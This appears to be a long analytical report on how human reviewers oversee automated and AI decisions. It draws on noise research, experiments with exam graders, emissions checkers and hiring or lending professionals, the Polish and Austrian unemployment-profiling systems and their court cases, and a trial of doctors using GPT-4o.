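One way to reduce noise is to have people score a case independently before they discuss it. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that when the boss speaks first, everyone else drifts towards the boss's answer. Wahid and colleagues suspect that this happens on tumour boards, where doctors discuss a patient's treatment together, and suggest that members write down their recommendations first. Averaging independent scores also reduces noise. If three reviewers from a pool as noisy as the one in the example scored each file, averaging would be expected to cut the noise term from 48 to 16. The bias term would stay at 16, and the work would triple.

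Chen and colleagues used a version of this in their main study. Three annotators scored each decision alone, and the median stood unless their scores were far apart or one of them disputed a critical action. About 23% of decisions met the conditions for going to a senior physician. Senior physicians also checked a random tenth of the rest and moved only 2% of those across a threshold for harm or acceptability. That suggests the rule identified most of the cases that needed senior review, but the senior physicians could see the annotators' scores and reasons and may have deferred to them.

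Pooling verdicts can also fail. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the combined verdicts of four AI judges were no closer to clinicians' verdicts than those of the best single judge. Accepting an answer on a two-two tie did especially badly, because it accepted too many answers that the stricter clinician rejected. Human panels may behave differently, but they too will be lenient if all their members are.

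A second remedy is to score each factor separately. Kahneman argues that people form an early impression and then look for evidence to support it, and that working through subproblems interrupts this. Chen and colleagues kept validity and harm apart for another reason, because an unjustified test may do no harm while a defensible treatment may carry real risk. Separate scores can also show where people disagree. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people rated comments on seven features, and agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.81 for respect to 0.54 for status. A manager with those results would know to rewrite the definition of status first. Neither study compared separate scores with a single overall score, so neither shows that splitting a judgement makes people agree more.

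The third is to give reviewers shared reference cases. Sibony says that people agree more when they compare one person with another than when they use an absolute scale, because "outstanding" means different things to different raters. A reference case turns an absolute judgement into a comparison, but he gives no trial results. Similarly, radiation oncologists' guidelines for outlining tumours often include atlases of worked images. Wahid and colleagues credit guidelines and checklists with more consistent treatment and better outcomes, though they do not test this in their editorial.

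The data from Ward and colleagues offer a small hint about what reference cases might achieve. When they kept only papers with at least two ratings and experts who had rated at least two papers, differences in severity shrank but differences in weighting hardly changed. Regular raters may have picked up a shared sense of how strict to be without coming to value the same things. Alternatively, the model may have had too little information about people who rated only once.

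### Uniform rules and individual circumstances

A rule can replace noise with bias. Suppose the employer in the example writes a scoring rule, and all three reviewers now give the applicants the same scores, 42, 52 and 62, each 8 points too low. Noise is zero, but the mean squared error is still 64. Applicant 2, who failed with one of the three reviewers before the rule, now fails with all of them.

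American judges complained instead that uniform rules ignore the individual. Judge Marvin Frankel had campaigned against unequal sentences after cases like that of two men convicted of cashing counterfeit cheques for under $60 each. One got 30 days in prison and the other got 15 years. In the best-known audit that followed, 208 federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 fictitious cases. Kahneman told Hidden Brain that where the average sentence was seven years, two judges would typically differ by more than three years. Congress then restricted judges' discretion, and studies found that the variation fell.

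Many judges hated the guidelines. In 1994 Judge José Cabranes said that their "arcane and mechanistic computations" undermined the legitimacy of sentencing. The Supreme Court later made the guidelines advisory. According to Kahneman, noise then rose sharply again, although judges were happier. Black defendants were among those whom the judges' greater discretion harmed most.

Kahneman replies to the judges that each of them is convinced of having weighed every detail justly, yet a respected colleague would pass a different sentence on the same file. This is a strong answer to the claim that discretion tracks individual circumstances, because sentences in a noise audit differ even though the circumstances are identical. But it doesn't show that the guidelines were good. Everyone in a noise audit gets the same file, so the audit can't detect whether a rule makes people treat cases alike that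 should be treated differently. An employer could test for that by giving reviewers two applications with the same career gap, identical except that only one explains the gap by serious illness, and comparing the outcomes.

Wahid and colleagues similarly concede that following a checklist strictly may constrain a doctor's judgement in an unusual case. Kahneman and colleagues favour replacing judgement with simple formulas where possible, but they still want managers to monitor the formulas and have the authority to override them in clear-cut cases.

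An Econlib review of the book argues that if tighter rules should constrain judgement, computers will probably apply them with less noise than people. This is a problem for human review of AI, because a reviewer who only reapplies the tool's criteria adds delay and perhaps some noise. It seems better to be strict about what reviewers must open and consider, especially material the tool could not weigh, and looser about what they must conclude. Some noise would remain, but a manager could compare the reasons in the override log to see whether two reviewers were treating the same circumstance differently.

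## Experiments with reviewers who were given no method

The annotators in the hospital study had written definitions of validity and harm. Many informal reviewers have only their employer's instruction to check a system's output, and must work out how to do it themselves. Three recent studies put people in roughly this position, with exam grades, company emissions figures, and applicants for jobs and loans. None compared reviewers who had a procedure with reviewers who didn't, so they can't show that a procedure works. But they suggest why people left to themselves review differently, and some of the reasons look much easier to fix than others.

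### Checking an automated exam grader

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Six were computer science students and six were psychology researchers, mostly doctoral students. They attended in groups of three, and all had graded exams before.

Each participant had 20 minutes and received printed answers to two exercises, 41 per exercise, with a sample solution and the points the system had given. The instructions said that university rules required a person to check whether the system had graded the tests validly or to identify possible errors, and that the check should be faster than grading by hand. They did not say how many answers to check, which errors mattered most, or who would be responsible for a wrong grade.

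Most participants began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their points with the system's. With 82 answers in 20 minutes, they had about 15 seconds for each, and all four groups later agreed that checking everything was unrealistic. One participant knew that the job was to oversee the AI, but said the layout of the answers brought back "old habits of grading exams".

When participants reflected on the task, they described several narrower goals, each supporting different answers. The last column below is an inference from their choices.

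| Goal | Answers to open | Mistakes likely to go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Get every grade right** | All of them | Those in answers the reviewer doesn't reach |
| **Find points the AI should not have given** | Unusual answers, and those with zero or full points | Those in ordinary answers with middling points |
| **Stop students failing unfairly** | Those where lost points cause a fail | Overgenerous grades |
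| **Finish quickly or have fun** | Easy or entertaining ones | Those in difficult answers |

Two members of the same computer science group followed the same instruction in nearly opposite ways. One concentrated on answers with full points because that seemed most efficient, but felt bad about only being able to take points away. The other looked for students who might fail because of a mistake by the AI, reasoning that a few extra points do a student no harm.

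Suppose the system had given five answers too many points and five others too few, and each of these two reviewers found every mistake of the kind they were looking for. They would change five grades each, with no overlap. They would agree on 72 of the 82 answers, or 88%, but Cohen's kappa would be slightly below zero. The two might have agreed completely if they had opened the same answers. Without a record of which answers each of them opened, a manager couldn't see this, and might conclude that they had different standards and send them on a grading course.

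Participants were unsure whether the instruction meant a quality check, for which a sample of answers is enough, or that a person was responsible for every student's grade, which would take more than a sample. One felt that somebody had to be responsible for the grade because "we can't say it is the AI".

This confusion carried over into the review screens the groups later designed. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each test and included only a button for finishing the whole task, partly to stop themselves from regrading everything. That design suits a quality check, but pressing "finish" on a set of tests would not amount to meaningful involvement in each student's grade.

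The workshops are better evidence of the range of possible approaches than of how common each one is. Faas and colleagues told participants not to worry about doing the task as well as possible, and asked them to think about different goals and how enjoyable each would be. That question may have partly prompted the goal of having fun. The instructions also warned that such work can be tiring and frustrating, and said that evidence shows people can't make AI systems more accurate. Participants' complaints of boredom and frustration therefore deserve less weight. The researchers did not report how many grading mistakes anyone caught, so we can't tell which selection worked best.

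Still, the reviewers knew the subject and had marked exams before. They knew from that background how to grade an answer, but not which of 82 graded answers to look at.

### When rejecting an answer takes more work than accepting it

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did not let participants choose what to check. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States the same ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions from purchased electricity in a given year. Participants said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, which let them control the errors.

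These reviewers had a short tutorial, two worked examples, and rules at the bottom of every screen about what counted as a correct figure, but they had no steps to follow for checking one.

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three conditions. Some participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Accepting a figure never took extra work. The researchers also made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, to see whether first impressions lasted. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored everyone on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

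People who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but Beck and colleagues found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics and the other conditions.

People can miss more errors without becoming less accurate. For example, suppose 100 reviewers work under each rule, so that each group sees 400 wrong figures and 300 correct ones. These counts are invented, but they match the accuracy rates in the study.

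| | Wrong figures rejected | Correct figures rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mark as wrong** | 280 of 400 | 118 of 300 | 462 of 700 (66%) |
| **Mark as wrong and enter the correct figure** | 270 of 400 | 94 of 300 | 476 of 700 (68%) |

The second group misses ten more errors but avoids 24 needless rejections.

Beck and colleagues interpret the drop in rejections as people avoiding effort, which is consistent with similar findings from surveys. Having to enter a figure could also have sent some people back to the table, where they found that the suggestion was right. That would explain why there were fewer needless rejections, but not why more errors got through.

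Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. In hiring, an applicant loses a chance at a job when a reviewer lets a wrongly low score stand, while a needless override may only mean one more interview for the employer. An employer that cares mostly about the first kind of mistake shouldn't be very reassured by the 68%.

An override log can create the same imbalance if reviewers have to explain each override but can accept an output with one click. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave similarly if rejecting an AI's recommendation required extra documentation. They can't tell from their experiment, because the participants were crowdworkers who had less at stake and worked on only ten emissions tables. Loan officers might find the extra work more burdensome after a few hundred files, or their sense of professional duty might outweigh the burden.

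Effort was one difficulty, and applying the rules seemed to be another. Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved a mistyped digit and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules, even though the rules were on the screen. One correct suggestion depended on a distinction between two accounting methods, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Each result comes from very few tables, so the exact rates may be unreliable, but it seems people can have a written rule in front of them and still be unable to apply it.

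### Sceptics, bonuses and time

A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Among the 1,230 who completed both the questions and the task, those with less favourable attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

These results don't justify recruiting sceptics. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that the adjustments missed. The test also favoured sceptics, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose that a sceptic rejects 75% of wrong outputs and 35% of correct ones, while an enthusiast rejects 65% and 30%. On the seven tables, the sceptic would be right 71% of the time and the enthusiast 67%. With a tool that errs in only 5% of cases, the sceptic would be right about 66%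 of the time and the enthusiast about 70%. The sceptic would still catch more errors, but would also reject more correct outputs.

Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a consistent difference. Beck and colleagues think participants may already have been trying hard, although the bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it.

Time was not a reliable sign of care either. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. After adjusting for other factors, though, the researchers found that people who spent longer on the whole task were more accurate. A manager could reasonably worry about a reviewer who spends six seconds on each file, but shouldn't conclude much from a difference between 50 and 60 seconds.

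### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased AI

There is less evidence about professionals who use AI to choose between people. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring technology in Denmark, note that few studies compare the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI, and by people with AI support.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

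The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Human resources professionals earned more if they hired someone who had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if they chose someone who had repaid more. Both groups could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence, which the researchers called an interview score.

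The researchers randomly assigned participants to choose alone, to see grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, or to see grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants learned which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. They could ignore the grades but had no rule for when to do so.

Most participants made little use of the AI's advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

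| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring:** average sums solved by the people chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Average if participants had always followed the AI | | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| **Lending:** average points repaid by the people chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Average if participants had always followed the AI | | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Participants would have earned more by following either AI, especially the discriminatory one. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. Even so, reviewers with the generic AI faced a conflict between earning more and treating people fairly.

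### Whether the reviewers prevented discrimination

Participants who worked without an AI favoured women and Germans on average. The preference for women disappeared among those who used the fair AI. Those who used the generic AI were less likely to choose Italians.

The two accounts of the experiment differ on how the generic AI affected gender bias. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, says that it turned a bias against men into a bias against women. The detailed results in the longer report describe a smaller bias against men overall and a bias against women among male participants. The result for nationality is therefore easier to rely on.

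The EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. A later summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Advice that people mostly ignore can still make their decisions more discriminatory. If a biased tool changes five choices in every 100, each reviewer will look quite independent, but 500 of 10,000 decisions will change.

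Participants also had their own biases. Before they saw any applicants, they rated how much each characteristic mattered and which type of person they preferred. Only 17% said that gender was irrelevant, and 10% said that nationality was. People who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. German participants still favoured Germans when they used the fair AI.

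Gaudeul and colleagues considered the more worrying possibility that accurate advice would help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Someone who can only guess at two applicants' abilities may sometimes overestimate the woman and hire her despite preferring men. With an exact rating, the same person would know when the man was close enough in ability to choose instead. They found no clear sign of this. Stated preferences influenced choices about as much with an AI as without one.

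Participants had little insight into how they used the AI. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations. Participants also rated the generic AI as no less fair than the fair one, although the researchers had told them how it worked. An organisation that asks its reviewers how they use a tool may therefore get sincere but inaccurate answers.

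There are good reasons not to apply the exact results to real hiring. The researchers asked participants which gender and nationality they preferred and then showed them their answers, which may have made acting on those preferences seem acceptable. A real recruiter would usually have a CV and could face legal consequences for discriminating, while these participants earned a few euros. Of the 2,852 people who started the survey, the researchers also excluded 985 because of their answers to questions that tested whether they understood the task. But because participants were randomly assigned, the evidence that the biased AI affected choices in this setting is fairly convincing.

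### What participants said afterwards

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each. Seven of them, all Italian, also joined one of two workshops. Most were positive about using AI at work, especially for analysing data. They trusted it less to judge qualities such as interview performance, and believed they were better than AI at weighing individual circumstances.

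When the reviewers' own idea of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they generally put the company first, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They complained that they had no feedback on whether their decisions were right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI's recommendation.

This request is not evidence that guidance would have improved the reviewers' choices, because nobody in the experiment received any. Their deference to employers suggests that they would try to follow a written procedure, even a bad one.

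### What a written procedure could change

The evidence is stronger for some causes of uneven review than for others. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned the extra work of correcting, so it probably did cause people to reject fewer suggestions. Attitudes to AI and personal preferences were associated with different decisions, but the researchers only measured them, so these associations could partly reflect other differences between people. The evidence that an undefined task leads reviewers to check different things comes mainly from what 12 people said in workshops. Unfortunately, that is also the cause that a written procedure could address most directly.

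For the exam graders, a procedure could require reviewers to read every answer that leaves a student just below the pass mark, then ten others at random. If there were 12 borderline answers, reviewers would have about 55 seconds for each of the 22 answers instead of 15. They would all check the same borderline cases, and the random sample would give some idea of how the system performed elsewhere. The university would still have to decide, openly, whether it could leave the other 60 grades unreviewed.

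A procedure could also settle what reviewers should aim for. On average, the hiring and lending professionals rated fairness and efficiency about equally important, and they had no instruction on which to put first when a biased AI preferred the more profitable applicant. An employer can set that priority in a sentence rather than leave each reviewer to choose.

Employers also partly control how much effort it takes to correct an output, although a careless procedure could increase it. They could require a short reason for accepting an output as well as for rejecting it, but busy reviewers might just paste the same sentence into every file. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge whether outputs are correct and a separate group fix those the first group rejects. A separate correction team costs money, and dividing the work seems more promising where finding the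 right answer takes much longer than noticing a wrong one.

Attitudes to AI are harder to change with a written procedure. A procedure can require a sceptic and an enthusiast to open the same documents, but they may still differ on how much evidence they need before rejecting the tool's answer. Managers could test both on a mix of seeded errors and outputs known to be correct, to see whether either accepts too many errors or rejects too many correct outputs. A test made up mostly of errors, like the seven tables in the experiment, would overstate the sceptic's accuracy.

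A rule against considering gender or nationality is unlikely to remove a reviewer's preferences, particularly those the reviewer isn't aware of. A procedure could hide these details where reviewers don't need them, but a name or a school on a CV will often reveal them. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring overrides for signs of bias. That means breaking the override rate down by group, much as the employer with the red, amber and green ratings would have to break it down by rating. Suppose that a tool recommends 100 Germans and 100 Italians with similar qualifications, and a reviewer overrides 10 recommendations for Germans and 30 for Italians. The overall override rate is an unremarkable 20%, but the rate for Italians is three times the rate for Germans.

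## Profiling the unemployed in Poland and Austria: when instructions discourage correction

The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Clerks in Polish job centres had guidance on correcting a computer's decision, but it seems to have made them less willing to do so. Austria's employment service later planned a similar scoring system with almost the opposite instructions, but the data protection authority stopped it before the national launch. The Polish case is therefore better evidence of how reviewers behave, while the Austrian litigation is more useful for understanding how judges treat an agency's assurance that it has trained its reviewers.

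### Three profiles and the help attached to them

Polish authorities had spent years on large IT projects in public administration, according to *E-government in the welfare state* (2016) by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. In May 2014 the labour ministry introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance* explains that the profile determined which programmes a person could receive, such as job placement, vocational training or an apprenticeship.

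The job centre collected eight pieces of data at registration, including age, gender, disability, knowledge of foreign languages and length of unemployment. A clerk then collected another 15 in a computer-based interview. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, notes that the questions looked open-ended but had fixed answers. The clerk had to choose from 22 answers for the main obstacle to returning to work. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on the information society, each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, and an algorithm turned the result into a profile.

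The Polish system placed about 2% of unemployed people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that it shut about a third of the unemployed out of most programmes and gave them no right of appeal. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the law did not entitle people to learn how the computer had assessed them or to demand human intervention. The clerk was therefore the main safeguard against a wrong profile.

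Clerks were in some ways well placed to recognise when a profile didn't fit, because they heard the whole explanation behind an answer, while the computer received only the answer. For example, a woman might explain that she can't take a job because the only bus leaves before her child's school opens. The clerk has to record either childcare or transport as the main obstacle, and the two answers may earn different points.

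### The handbook and the trainer's warning

Clerks could change a profile, but they rarely did. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) is the main study of why, and the Dutch data protection authority (AP) cites it on two points in its draft guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Staff were told in a handbook that the system recorded any change, including a correction to the data. An adviser from the pilot also recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because "the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves".

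The AP attributes the rarity of corrections to fear of punishment, though it gives no rate. The quoted warning is one person's memory of one trainer, and the guide treats it as only part of the explanation. A later mixed-methods study, *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), identifies four kinds of influence on clerks' oversight: policy, organisational, professional and technological. No group of clerks used the same system without the warnings, so it is impossible to say how many corrections the warnings prevented. They plausibly prevented some, because in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, merely having to type in a number made people reject fewer figures, and Polish clerks had reason to worry about their superiors.

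It seems doubtful that clerks made few corrections because the profiles were usually right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading*, concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the algorithm's designers had misapplied a psychometric model and adjusted the formula to fit prior assumptions instead of results. Unreliable data should have given clerks plenty to correct, since a clerk may notice a wrong answer on the form. But a clerk can hardly notice that the formula gives an answer too many points.

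The count of corrections may also understate how often clerks disagreed with the system. The clerk who reviewed the profile had also entered the interview answers, so a clerk who had worked out roughly how the scoring worked could choose a different one of the 22 obstacles and get a more suitable profile without correcting anything. If clerks did this, no override log would show their judgement, and other clerks could not learn from it.

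### The ministry's reasons

The ministry had a reasonable motive for monitoring corrections. Polish job centres had been accused of "creaming", or giving the more skilled unemployed preferential access to programmes. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* reports that officials and experts presented the algorithm as a remedy. They said it would standardise assessments across the country, make the rules for allocating help uniform, and make spending "rational" and "efficient".

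This is an argument for reducing noise, and clerks who corrected profiles by instinct could bring back the old differences between job centres. A clerk might use corrections to favour the skilled applicants whom the system was meant to stop clerks from favouring, and the ministry would need records to find that out.

However, profiles that are assigned uniformly can all contain the same error. The ministry could have checked for favouritism by comparing corrected and uncorrected cases. Warning people that they will have to explain any correction discourages good corrections as well as bad ones.

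### When only corrections leave a trace

An invented example shows the clerk's incentives. Suppose a clerk is 80% sure that a profile is wrong, and that anyone who later checks the case will recognise the right answer. If the ministry checks every correction but never checks accepted profiles, the clerk has a 20% chance of being blamed for a mistake after correcting the profile and no chance after accepting it, even though the profile is probably wrong.

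| What the ministry checks | Risk of blame if the clerk corrects | Risk of blame if the clerk accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Every correction, no acceptances** | 20% | 0% |
| **One in ten of each** | 2% | 8% |

Under the first rule, even a clerk who is 99% certain that a correction is right takes a 1% risk by making it and no risk by accepting the system's result. The clerk also has to explain an override even when it is correct. Under the second rule, the safer choice for the clerk is also the one more likely to be right for the unemployed person.

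Under the first rule, the ministry's checkers can catch a clerk who made a bad correction, but never one who let a bad profile stand, because they have no reason to open that file. As clerks learn to avoid corrections, the log of corrections gets shorter, and the ministry may take this as a sign that the tool is working well.

Organisations should still record overrides, because without a record a manager cannot tell whether a clerk is correcting errors or acting on prejudice. The trouble comes from recording and questioning only the decisions to override the system. Organisations that want a reliable log also have to ask for reasons, or check a sample of cases, when reviewers agree with the system. What managers do with the explanations also matters, as does how they ask for them. A clerk is more likely to fill in a form after hearing "Tell us what the system missed" than after hearing "explain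 yourself".

### How the Polish system ended

The Polish government decided to scrap the system, which operated from 2014 to 2019. Civil society groups and Poland's data protection authority had criticised it before its launch, mainly because people could not see how it reached decisions or because of how it handled personal data. Panoptykon obtained details of how it worked through freedom of information requests. AlgorithmWatch also points to organisational shortcomings within the employment services.

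GISWatch counts the end of profiling as a successful human rights intervention. The campaign's success is not evidence of how clerks reviewed the profiles, because the objections to secrecy and the use of personal data would have applied equally if clerks had corrected one profile in five.

### Austria's score and the adviser's part in it

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing its own system in 2016. Its name in English is the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System, or AMAS. The fullest official description is in Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment by the country's Supreme Administrative Court. AMAS estimated a person's probability of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period, using ten inputs:

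- age group, gender and nationality group
- education, occupational group and previous career
- health impairments and care responsibilities
- the regional labour market and how long the person's case had been open

The estimate placed each person in a group with high, medium or low chances. The AMS wanted to give the middle group the most support. People in the low group could still get 90% to 95% of support measures, but not expensive specialised training, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

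AMAS left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing. It also divided education into only three levels: compulsory schooling, an apprenticeship or a secondary school diploma. A carpenter and an electrician would therefore have the same education level, and an adviser would have to consider what each could do. In an answer published by the Austrian Parliament, the labour minister said that only advisers could judge matters such as a person's capacity for self-help.

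The AMS designed its instructions to address these gaps. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides from a German e-government centre, lists the main instructions. Advisers were to treat the score as a second opinion, discuss it with the person in a compulsory interview and take any fears seriously. They received systematic training in avoiding bias, and the AMS planned to monitor for advisers who routinely adopted the scores.

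The Polish ministry told clerks that it would look at their corrections, while the AMS told advisers that it would look for a lack of corrections. Austrian advisers also had to record any disagreement when a job seeker saw his or her chances differently, so accepting the computer's low score wasn't always the option with the least paperwork.

Monitoring for routine acceptance could encourage unnecessary changes if managers looked only at how often advisers changed the system's classifications. Suppose AMAS put ten of an adviser's 200 clients in the wrong group, and the adviser corrected all ten, a change rate of 5%. If managers questioned anyone below 10%, this adviser would have to change ten correct classifications to avoid attention.

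### Three rulings on whether advisers really decide

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from January 1, 2021, the day its use was to become compulsory, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. Among other objections, the authority argued that AMAS made automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits. It accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but did not consider them binding. It also warned that advisers might adopt scores routinely because the AMS had shortened consultations.

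The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It found that the AMS had issued guidelines and instructions and trained advisers so that they would not accept scores without question. The court considered the guidelines binding, and because they gave advisers the final decision, it concluded that the decision was not fully automated. It declined to consider whether hurried advisers would follow the guidelines in practice, because it held that this concerned how well the AMS prevented misuse, not whether the system was lawful.

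The data protection authority appealed, and the legal test changed while the case was pending. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. A poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank's action depended decisively on it, even though the bank formally made the choice.

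Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this to AMAS and set aside the 2020 judgment. It accepted that training and instructions might show that advisers did not sort people *exclusively* by the score. But they did not rule out that the score was *decisive*. An adviser may ask about debts, housing and motivation in every interview and still end up following the score for 98 clients in 100. The adviser has thought about each case, but someone who knew only the scores could have predicted nearly all the results. (The score might simply be right that often, so the figure alone would not settle the matter either.)

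The judges said the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered, how much those factors counted, or how advisers were supposed to use the score. They sent the case back for a hearing on these points. If the score proved decisive, they saw nothing in the employment service law that would permit this.

On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of the AMS. PPC Land reports that the court found advisers always interviewed the person before assessing his or her chances, and were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in each case. Advisers could read an explanation of the classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. AMAS could not overwrite an adviser's correction. Each office also had an ombudsman for complaints. The court saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive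 despite these measures.

The court did not permit an ordinary appeal, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The victory had little practical effect. The AMS had deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 because the ban also covered storing the data, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports, and it does not intend to revive the project.

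### Which court spoke about training

The Dutch guide says that the Federal Administrative Court required the AMS to train and instruct advisers so that they would not adopt scores uncritically, but it cites the Supreme Administrative Court's 2023 judgment. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) gives the same case number for that court, and the legal database JUSLINE files another summary from the same series under that number (*RS Vwgh 2023/12/21 Ro 2021/04/0010*, 2023). The guide can't have meant the Federal Administrative Court's second ruling, because the guide appeared six months before that ruling.

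The confusion probably arose because both courts discussed the same training. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court found that the AMS had provided it. In 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court repeated this finding but held that it was not enough to settle the case. Its reasoning on automated decisions doesn't impose a duty to train. An organisation that relies on the guide's summary might wrongly think that the court asked for reviewers to be trained.

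### What the Austrian ruling is worth as evidence

The 2025 judgment favours written instructions that give reviewers real authority, access to explanations and protection for their corrections, which is much better than a general promise of training. But the ruling is mainly about how AMAS was designed, and the system never became compulsory nationwide. Records from a pilot that began at the end of 2018 could have shown how often advisers changed a score, but the AMS presumably lost them when it deleted the data.

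The lack of signs that advisers would defer to the score is therefore weak evidence that they would have resisted it. Polish clerks could also change the result, and a court that read only the rule allowing this might have viewed it favourably. The Austrian instructions were clearly better, and I would expect advisers working under them to make more corrections. Still, the data protection authority reasonably worried about short consultations, which better instructions would not lengthen.

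Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that the courts had now confirmed the agency acted lawfully, and that its aim had been to help people sooner and get more of them into work. He complained that public prejudgement had damaged trust in institutions, and put the value of the lost work at around €2.5 million. His point about legality is fair, but the courts did not decide whether AMAS would have helped people find work.

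### Objections that better review would not remove

Much of the criticism of both systems has little to do with reviewers. Panoptykon argued that the Polish criteria led to discrimination. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between Polish law and the algorithm meant to apply it. In Austria, the disability organisation ÖZIV said in *Heftige Kritik an der Wiedereinführung des AMS-Algorithmus* that AMAS would make the labour market considerably worse for disabled people. The Austrian Academy of Sciences (OeAW) recommended transparency and rights of access and objection, as well as new skills for advisers, in a study summarised in its *AMS algorithm*.

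Only the last of these recommendations is about the reviewers. A well-trained adviser can notice that AMAS has underestimated someone and move that person to a higher group. But if a disabled job seeker's chances really are low, perhaps because employers discriminate, the score is accurate and the adviser has no error to correct. The agency and the legislature should decide whether that person loses access to expensive training, and an adviser's override is a poor way to settle it.

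## Doctors trained to check an AI's diagnoses

The Austrian employment service could tell the courts that it had trained its advisers, but nobody measured whether trained advisers caught the scoring system's mistakes. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan came closer to measuring this for doctors, in three randomised trials where doctors diagnosed written cases. Every doctor had already taken a course on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered how to get answers from an LLM and how to judge them.

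### What access to GPT-4o added

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 60 trained doctors to use conventional resources either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient). Graders scored the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

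Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and the others averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

This is a large benefit, but it doesn't show that the doctors were checking the AI. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so a doctor who copied its answers would have scored about 83%. A high score on this test could therefore come from accepting the AI's answers uncritically. LUMS reports that the doctors did outperform the AI in 31% of cases, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the research, attributes to warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed.

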